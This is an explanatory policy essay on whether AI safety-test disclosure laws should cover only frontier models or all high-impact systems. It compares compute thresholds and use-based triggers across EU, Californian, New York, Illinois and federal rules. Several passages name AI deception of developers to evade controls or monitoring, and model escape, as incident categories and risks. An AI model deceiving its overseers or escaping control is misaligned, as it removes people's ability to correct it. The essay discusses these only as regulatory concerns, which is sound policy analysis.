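# Should AI Safety Test Disclosure Cover Only the Most Powerful Models or All High-Impact Systems?

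## What the rules require, and how a law decides whom they cover

AI safety test disclosure means testing an AI model or product for dangerous behaviour and reporting the results to someone outside the company that made it. The large AI companies began doing this voluntarily. The European Union made parts of it compulsory in August 2025, California followed in January 2026, and a New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

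Laws decide who must comply in two main ways. Some cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, whatever people use them for. Others cover high-impact systems, which are AI systems of any size used where an error can seriously affect someone's health, safety, rights or livelihood. Frontier rules respond to concerns such as a chatbot helping someone build a biological weapon, while high-impact rules respond to concerns such as a small program putting emergency patients in the wrong order.

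### Testing, disclosing and getting permission

The term "safety testing requirements" covers three obligations, though people often speak of them as one. A legislature can impose one without the others.

A law can impose a duty to test a product, a duty to disclose the results, or a duty to obtain someone else's approval before selling it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes a duty to test on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their obligations include evaluations with standardised protocols and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Medical devices are the usual example of products that need approval. *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, explains that AI in such products counts as high-risk where EU product law already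 requires a third-party assessment before sale.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows that a law can keep some of these duties and drop others. The version signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required a yearly independent audit. Amendments in March 2026 deleted both provisions, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law now mostly requires disclosure and incident reporting. The deleted prohibition was weaker than an approval duty because it let developers judge the risk themselves and release a model without anyone else's approval. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also prescribes no particular test. Large developers must write their own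 risk framework, follow it and publish summaries of the results.

It also matters whether the results go to the public, a regulator, or the buyer or deployer who will use the product. SB 53 requires companies to publish some information on a public website and to send some, on risks from internal use of their models, confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the European Commission, EU rules require providers to keep technical documentation that the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) can see on request, and to give a separate set of documents to companies that build on the model. The document they must publish is a summary of the training content, not test results.

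*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving details of current and upcoming training runs only to government, because they are commercially sensitive. Safety evaluations, incidents and safeguards would go to government, independent experts, and other developers that contribute information themselves. This scheme is sensible for biological or cyber risk, but it leaves out hospitals and employers, who most need the results for a high-impact system. A hospital choosing a triage tool wants to know how often the tool is wrong about patients like its own, and a confidential summary held by a state emergency office would not help it find out.

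### Models, systems and training compute

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product around it, with its data, tools, interface and users. Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", trains the model or builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use. These roles overlap in practice. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model is the developer of a system and a customer for a model, and it is also a deployer if it runs the product itself.

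The line between model and system is less clear than the laws imply. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". Many of the model definitions described a model only as part of a system. The paper also describes a Chinese case in which a court had to draw the line. The court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material, and placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. Frontier rules apply mainly to models and high-impact rules mainly to systems, so where the boundary falls determines who has which duties.

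Most frontier laws identify powerful models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate it. For many large language models a simple approximation works:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter requires per token, which are roughly two as the token passes forward through the network and roughly four more as the training procedure works backward to correct it. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

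The other method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example from the guidelines, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gives about 10^23 FLOP.

The laws set their thresholds at round numbers of FLOP, the computing operations used in training. In the EU, 10^23 FLOP and an ability to generate language, images or video suggest that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and adds the duty to test. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. The 3.8-billion-parameter model would need about 1,300 times as much training to reach it.

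Measuring training computation involves judgement. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the actual figure. It counts the computation spent generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards, but excludes computation spent on failed experiments and safety evaluations.

### Four kinds of trigger and three tests of them

A scope trigger is the fact that brings a company, model or system under a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible triggers, of which compute is only one, into four kinds. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a frontier AI bill.

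Developer triggers depend on features of the company, such as headcount or revenue. US workplace safety rules, for example, partially exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. Cost triggers depend on what went into the model: money, data, energy or compute. Model triggers depend on properties of the finished model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. US law similarly limits lead in children's products by laboratory measurement. Impact triggers depend on how the model is used in the world, which can mean the number of users or the kind of use, such as hiring, housing, health or criminal justice. The EU's Digital Services Act goes by number of users, putting extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million a month.

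This scheme classes compute as a cost trigger, although legislators use it as a proxy for a model's power. The classification is useful because it separates the proxy from the power itself. Capability-based scope, where coverage depends on how powerful a model is, can use either a cost trigger, such as a compute threshold, or a direct measurement of the model. Entity-based scope uses developer triggers, and impact-based scope uses impact triggers.

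Bommasani and colleagues would start by matching the trigger to the purpose of the law, and then check it against three practical tests.

The first consideration is how early anyone can determine whether a law's trigger is met, because some duties are useless if they apply too late. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it can run evaluations only once a model exists and count users only after release. A company that learns it is covered after launch is too late to follow a rule on selecting training data carefully.

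Measurability also matters, because companies and regulators end up arguing over the result when a quantity is hard to measure or experts disagree about how to measure it. Methods for measuring compute are fairly settled, but methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities are not, and Bommasani and colleagues leave open which of these evaluations are trustworthy enough to carry legal weight.

Last, outsiders should be able to check whether a company is covered. If only the company knows, it can quietly decide that it is not, which Bommasani and colleagues say happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. Compute meets this test reasonably well, though the people who can check it are mostly those who run or monitor data centres. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to weigh all three tests each year when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

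Compute is a popular trigger largely because it does well on these tests. Impact triggers based on user numbers fail on timing, but those based on kinds of use do not, even though impact triggers in general have a reputation for it. Annex III of the AI Act, for example, lists high-risk systems "intended to be used" for certain purposes, and a company building a triage tool knows its purpose before it writes any code.

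The main difficulty with defining coverage by kind of use is deciding what counts as, for example, "recruitment". In draft examples from 2026, the European Commission treats a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, but not a tool that schedules interviews or helps an applicant polish a CV. The draft guidance on Annex III is 148 pages long, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

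### Four systems, four triggers

An invented example makes the differences concrete. Take four systems.

The frontier chatbot runs on a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its developer has billions of dollars in revenue. The public uses the chatbot for many purposes, from recipes to legal questions.

A company of thirty people made the triage classifier. When a patient arrives at an emergency department, it reads their age, vital signs and complaint and assigns a priority. Training it took a few hours on one ordinary computer.

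The hiring tool comes from a start-up that pays for access to the frontier chatbot's model. The start-up has done no training of its own, but has added instructions, a database of CVs and a screen that shows recruiters the applicants in ranked order.

The distilled model comes from a small laboratory that has published the model's weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Distillation uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

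The table applies one trigger of each kind, on its own. Actual laws often combine them.

| System | Developer: revenue above $500 million | Cost: more than 10^26 FLOP | Model: dangerous score on a capability test | Impact: a use on the EU's high-risk list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier chatbot | Covered | Covered | Covered if it scores above the line | Not covered, unless its maker offers it for a listed use |
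| Hospital triage classifier | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Hiring tool on a frontier model | Start-up not covered; model's developer covered | Underlying model covered; tool not covered | Underlying model covered if it scores above the line; tool not covered | Covered |
| Small distilled open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it kept the larger model's dangerous abilities | Not covered until someone builds it into a listed use |

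No column covers all four. The triage classifier is the simplest case. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage by name, and the classifier falls far short of every other trigger. No test of dangerous capabilities would flag it, because it has none and can only be wrong about who needs a doctor first.

Under the Commission's draft guidance, general-purpose AI can count as high-risk. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that whether it does depends largely on the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the marketing. A nurse who asks the chatbot to rank patients does not legally make it a triage system if its maker never offered it as one. An impact trigger based on reach would give a different result, since the EU can also consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

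Three of the four triggers cover the company behind the hiring tool's model, but under the US frontier laws that company's duties concern catastrophes, and it need not find out whether the start-up's ranking marks down women or disabled applicants. Only the impact trigger puts a duty on the start-up, which designed the ranking. The start-up's position would be less certain if it had retrained the model. In the EU, according to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. New York's definition counts fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total, and Cooley advises firms that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law now covers them.

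Compute thresholds work least well for distilled models. Suppose a small model has 8 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the laboratory generated with a 400-billion-parameter model and kept private. Training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating text needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 8 × 10^23. The total is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about one sixty-fifth of California's. The European Commission's guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model, even though most of the small model's ability came from it.

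Legislators know about this gap. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, as Skadden reported, but the March 2026 amendments removed that clause. The EU kept a fallback that lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This model or impact trigger backs up the cost trigger, but it works only if somebody notices the model.

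### From the 2023 executive order to SB 53

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced compute thresholds into US policy. It required developers to report the results of red-team tests (attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour) to the federal government for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data, as Kolt and colleagues note, so the order took some account of subject matter as well as compute. It has since been rescinded.

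The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses both a compute threshold for general-purpose models and a list of high-risk uses for systems.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. The bill would have required safety testing of powerful models before release, and it identified those models by the cost and compute of their training. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", and warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so. Exactly a year later, SB 53 became law. It required disclosure instead of pre-release testing, and kept a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

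The EU's high-risk rules, the broadest impact-based rules in this history, do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

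## The case for covering only the most powerful models

The EU's high-risk list is based on what a system is for. People who would cover only frontier models think that approach misses the worst dangers, because a model sold for ordinary office work may also be able to help someone make nerve gas or break into a power grid.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made this case early and at length. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which the proposed rules would probably cover. The paper defined frontier models as foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, enabling catastrophic cyberattacks, spreading disinformation tailored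 to each reader, and using deception to evade human control. American state laws later kept all of these except disinformation.

The paper uses "could" because many of its proposed safeguards have to be in place before anyone knows what a model can do. To find such models, it suggests starting with those trained using very large amounts of compute, such as 10^26 operations, which was perhaps more than any model had used at the time.

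### Dangers without a declared use

The same skill that makes a model good at writing and debugging code can help people find flaws in other people's code. Its developer may honestly describe it as a programming assistant, so a rule based on declared purpose would not catch it. Rules for hospitals or power companies would not help much either, because the people most likely to misuse the model are criminals and hostile governments, who do not answer to sector regulators. Anderljung and colleagues thought sector rules were valuable but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks.

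The paper's definition of a frontier model leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. In one experiment it cites, researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The definition excludes this system because anyone who builds a tool to find poisons knows what it is for, and ordinary liability or a targeted rule can apply to them. The developer of a general model may not know what it can do. So the case for treating general models separately depends on how hard their abilities are to foresee, as well as on the size of the possible harm.

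There is decent evidence that models can develop abilities that surprise their developers, though some of it is disputed. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills have sometimes appeared abruptly, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged. The argument doesn't depend on them, because a model can also gain abilities after release, when customers retrain it on their own data, connect it to search engines and other software, or find better ways of asking. For example, telling existing models to reason step by step made them noticeably better at solving problems.

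Buyers cannot easily find a model's dangerous abilities. A hospital can check its triage tool by comparing the tool's ratings with what later happened to the patients, but a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers has no reason to ask it about pathogens and could not judge the answer if it did. That leaves the testing to the developer or to specialists with access to the model.

Tests before release will still miss some dangers, because users as a group have found many abilities that developers missed. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. The paper therefore proposes requiring monitoring after release too, and a fresh risk assessment when something new turns up.

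### Danger before release

A law that applies only once a product reaches customers would come too late for some of these risks. A thief could copy a model's weights before its release and avoid the cost of training, which was tens of millions of dollars for a leading model in 2023. Running a finished model costs far less. Weights also spread quickly once outsiders have them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A developer may also use a model heavily inside the company before selling it, and the model could evade the developer's control during that time.

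The best real example came three years after the paper, in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's 2026 comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals, reports that the company gave the model only to a limited group of vetted organisations. The danger existed before any public release, and a list of high-risk uses would not have identified it.

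CSIS also points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to hold the model back, and that another company might have released it. This supports legally requiring tests before release, but it more strongly supports a power to block releases, which none of the state laws includes.

### Few companies to supervise

Frontier rules cover very few companies. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outsiders' estimates, and whether compute identifies the right models is disputed, but the argument here depends only on the order of magnitude. A small office could keep track of every covered developer. Judging whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen takes rare expertise, and a regulator would not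 have enough of it to assess every company that builds a hiring tool.

Defenders also want to spare small firms. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, made a similar argument for a federal bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. He said the bill would focus on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leave start-ups to spend their time building technology.

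The handful of rich, closely watched companies that build the most powerful models have not all tested them voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

### What California requires

SB 53 puts this view into law by defining two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

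Large and smaller developers must both publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. A smaller developer's report contains a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use, none of which is a test result. Only large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

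The assessments follow the company's own frontier AI framework, which large developers must publish and review every year. It describes how the company:

- sets the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests models against them;
- reduces the risks it finds, and takes the results into account when deciding on release or extensive internal use;
- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
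- responds to serious incidents.

The law lets each company set its own thresholds. A developer could set them very high and still comply, as long as it described them accurately and followed them. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The act's rules on internal use most clearly reflect the concern about danger before release. The act treats a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to someone outside, so a model kept in-house needs no transparency report. Instead, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries that cover such models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send these summaries.

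Both tiers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The text of the act in AGORA gives four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
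- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause applies before anyone is hurt. If a company discovered that a foreign government had copied its model's weights, these rules would not require it to tell California until the theft led to an injury. This is odd in a law meant to allow early action, since a regulator would want to be warned of such a theft.

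The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but face no fine under it if they don't. The act forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff who handle critical safety risks and report a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law.

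### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, copies most of California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version, she complained that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has California's two tiers, its definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of incident. It applies to people who train frontier models, so a company that only builds products on someone else's model has no obligations under it.

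New York differs mainly in supervision. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports, and large developers must register with it and share its running costs. The office can also write rules requiring further reporting or publication, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could be more important than the act's current requirements, because it lets New York add to them without passing another law.

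Illinois went further in July 2026. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and from tying the auditor's fee to the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents.

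The outside auditor in Illinois checks whether the company has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work, but does not have to test any models. A company with weak thresholds should therefore pass if it follows them faithfully. An audit would still catch a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it, which readers of the published documents cannot easily do.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
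|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Highest penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

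All three laws require less than Anderljung and colleagues proposed. Their paper recommended that outside experts examine models, that the results determine whether and how a company releases them, and that governments consider licences. According to CSIS, legislators added mandatory outside review to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and New York's audit duty and release ban were also dropped. CSIS attributes much of this to industry opposition. The three laws let outsiders see what companies say they test, but a reader who accepts the argument about surprise has reason to want someone other than the company to run the tests.

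### The federal position

Federal policy has come to focus on the same small group of companies, mostly without legislation. After Mythos, the White House considered an executive order that would have put advanced models through a government process before release. The order President Trump signed in early June 2026 only set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models. Around the same time, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

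On 12 June the government stopped relying on consent and used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Both models became available again on 1 July.

Several proposals in Congress would write oversight of frontier models into law. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the sponsors moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

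The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds two higher tiers based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. The $50 million revenue test would bring a well-funded company with few customers into the large tier, while the states' $500 million test leaves it in the lighter tier.

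The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report that includes risk assessments; California requires those assessments only from large developers. Large developers would also need a yearly compliance audit and a framework that meets federal minimum requirements. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike the Illinois audit, this review would assess the substance of the safeguards, but weighing the benefits of a general-purpose model against a small chance of mass death will leave a lot to the verifier's judgement.

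The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. Renewal would require a new finding, and the developer could challenge the order in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The bill also closes the gap in California's incident rules by counting stolen weights and loss of control as incidents whether or not anyone is hurt.

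The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, which fits poorly with the bill's own reasoning. Raising them would keep the law focused on the leading companies as training runs grow, but if smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law. California's legislature anticipated that problem in SB 53, finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

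None of these proposals had become law by mid-September 2026:

- **FRONTIER Act.** The House referred it to two committees on the day of its introduction, 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September.
- **Other House bills.** Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. In June the House Science Committee advanced an Obernolte bill to write the Commerce Department's testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
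- **Senate draft.** Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill for models with the most advanced capabilities. It would oblige developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in court. No text was public when Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described it on 14 September, and the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests.
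- **Hawley-Blumenthal bill.** This 2025 proposal comes closest to full pre-release testing. It would make developers above a compute threshold submit models to the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Serious harm short of catastrophe

The main objection to covering only the most powerful models is that most people harmed by AI will not be harmed in a catastrophe. The three state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without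 meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

That list omits ordinary error. Suppose a frontier chatbot gave wrong advice about drug doses in hundreds of hospitals and 200 patients died over a year. The deaths would not come from one incident, and the model would not have made a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control, so its developer could leave this risk out of its catastrophic risk assessments. The laws therefore miss some large harms from the models they cover, as well as every harm from a small triage classifier or hiring tool. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the biggest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and the warning also applies to SB 53.

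Some of this narrowness is avoidable in frontier rules. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models also asks developers to consider threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, as CSIS shows. Its incident rules cover the death of a single person, with a report due in ten days. A legislature can limit a law to a few models and still ask broad questions about them, though the law would not cover the classifier.

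Defenders reply that other laws deal with the remaining systems. All three state acts provide that their duties add to those under existing law and don't replace them. The FRONTIER Act would similarly preserve generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on how businesses use and deploy AI. For example, discrimination law would still apply to an employer that discriminates through software. Anderljung and colleagues made a similar but qualified argument. They called frontier regulation "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and wrote that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention. On that view, it is sensible for one law to cover only the most powerful models, but that is not an argument against a second law for high-impact systems.

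The reply is stronger on liability than on disclosure. A clause that preserves other law creates no new duty to test. Anti-discrimination law lets rejected applicants sue, but they won't do so unless they suspect the software discriminated against them, and disclosure rules are meant to produce the kind of test results that would raise that suspicion. Existing law requires testing before sale in some fields, such as medical devices. In other fields, the reply depends on whether a legislature has passed a similar rule, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

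The case also depends on Congress leaving the states room to act. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. Trahan's office acknowledged that this would displace a California law, unrelated to catastrophic risk, that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the draft would turn the floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI, which would displace most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A state could probably still require the maker of a hiring tool to test it for bias. But the sponsors' summary expressly protects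 only rules on deployers and users, and the maker might argue that it is neither.

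## The case for covering every high-impact system

The case for covering every high-impact system starts with the people hurt by an error. They can rarely detect it, and how badly it hurts them depends on the decision, whatever the size of the model. A job applicant rejected by ranking software usually learns only that there will be no interview. The applicant can't see how the software treated everyone else, so can't tell whether it marks down women or people with gaps in their CVs. A patient who waits too long because of a triage classifier is in the same position.

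Very simple software often makes these decisions. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning that make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as criminal risk or child maltreatment. They report in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that most relied on decades-old statistics, mainly regression on a few hand-picked variables, and that none used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. A compute threshold a billion times lower than California's would still miss most of these systems.

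One of their examples is a tool sold by Epic, which makes software for hospitals, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its input variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests partly measured how well it detected cases that doctors had already spotted. A hospital that received only the accuracy figure would have been misled, and would have learned more from a list of the variables.

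Whether a system is safe also depends on where it is used. A triage classifier that works well on adults in a city hospital may be dangerous in a children's ward, where normal heart rates are different. A language model that drafts emails can be far more capable than the classifier but able to cause harm in fewer ways.

### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the best-known argument for looking beyond the model in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model is not given. A developer could not prevent the model from writing phishing emails without preventing it from writing emails altogether. They make the same argument about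 biological weapons, since most of the questions an attacker needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory biology.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email filters, belong where attackers use a model's output. They would still test models, but mostly for early warning of what attackers can do, and they want outsiders to lead the testing. A developer that finds its model is useful to hackers, and can't fix the problem, would have to admit releasing it knowingly, so it is better off not finding out. A duty to disclose test results strengthens this incentive unless the law also controls who runs the tests.

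Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has limits. They make exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. They also think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents than to misuse, though they agree that anyone studying accidents has to look at the whole system and its context. In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argued that some protections work best on the model and others on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. This seems right, because a hospital can't judge a triage tool without seeing how it performs on its own patients, but a specialist can learn a good deal about a model's hacking ability without knowing who will use it.

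Anthropic's Mythos, which finds software vulnerabilities on its own, is a hard case for them. In 2024 they thought openly released models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accepted that language models bring real improvements there, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help for a while. But they put openly available models only months behind the best closed ones, and preferred to use the time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. They oppose giving governments broad power over what companies may release, but not disclosure, and they list transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides of the wider argument about AI risk support.

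### Two meanings of "regulate use"

People who want lawmakers to regulate the use of AI, and not the technology, belong to two camps with opposite views on disclosure.

Civil rights and consumer groups mostly want new duties to cover many more systems. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law backed the AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 Senate bill that would have required independent audits, before and after deployment, of algorithms used in decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Consumer Reports supported Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI and asked legislators to strengthen it. Some safety engineers hold similar views. After the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments discussed frontier models, AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece complaining that the debate had taken a wrong turn and looked increasingly like "safety washing".

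The other camp, mostly in industry, wants governments to enforce existing law against people who misuse AI and to put no new duties on developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, has argued for punishing harmful uses while leaving model development largely alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not share this view, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) summarises its reasoning that developers need room to experiment without licences and numerous technical standards. On this view, the law already covers fraud committed with a chatbot, because fraud is illegal whatever tools are used.

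The civil rights groups would require the start-up behind the hiring tool to test whether its ranking penalizes women before selling it, and to disclose the result. Andreessen Horowitz's approach would leave the matter to discrimination law.

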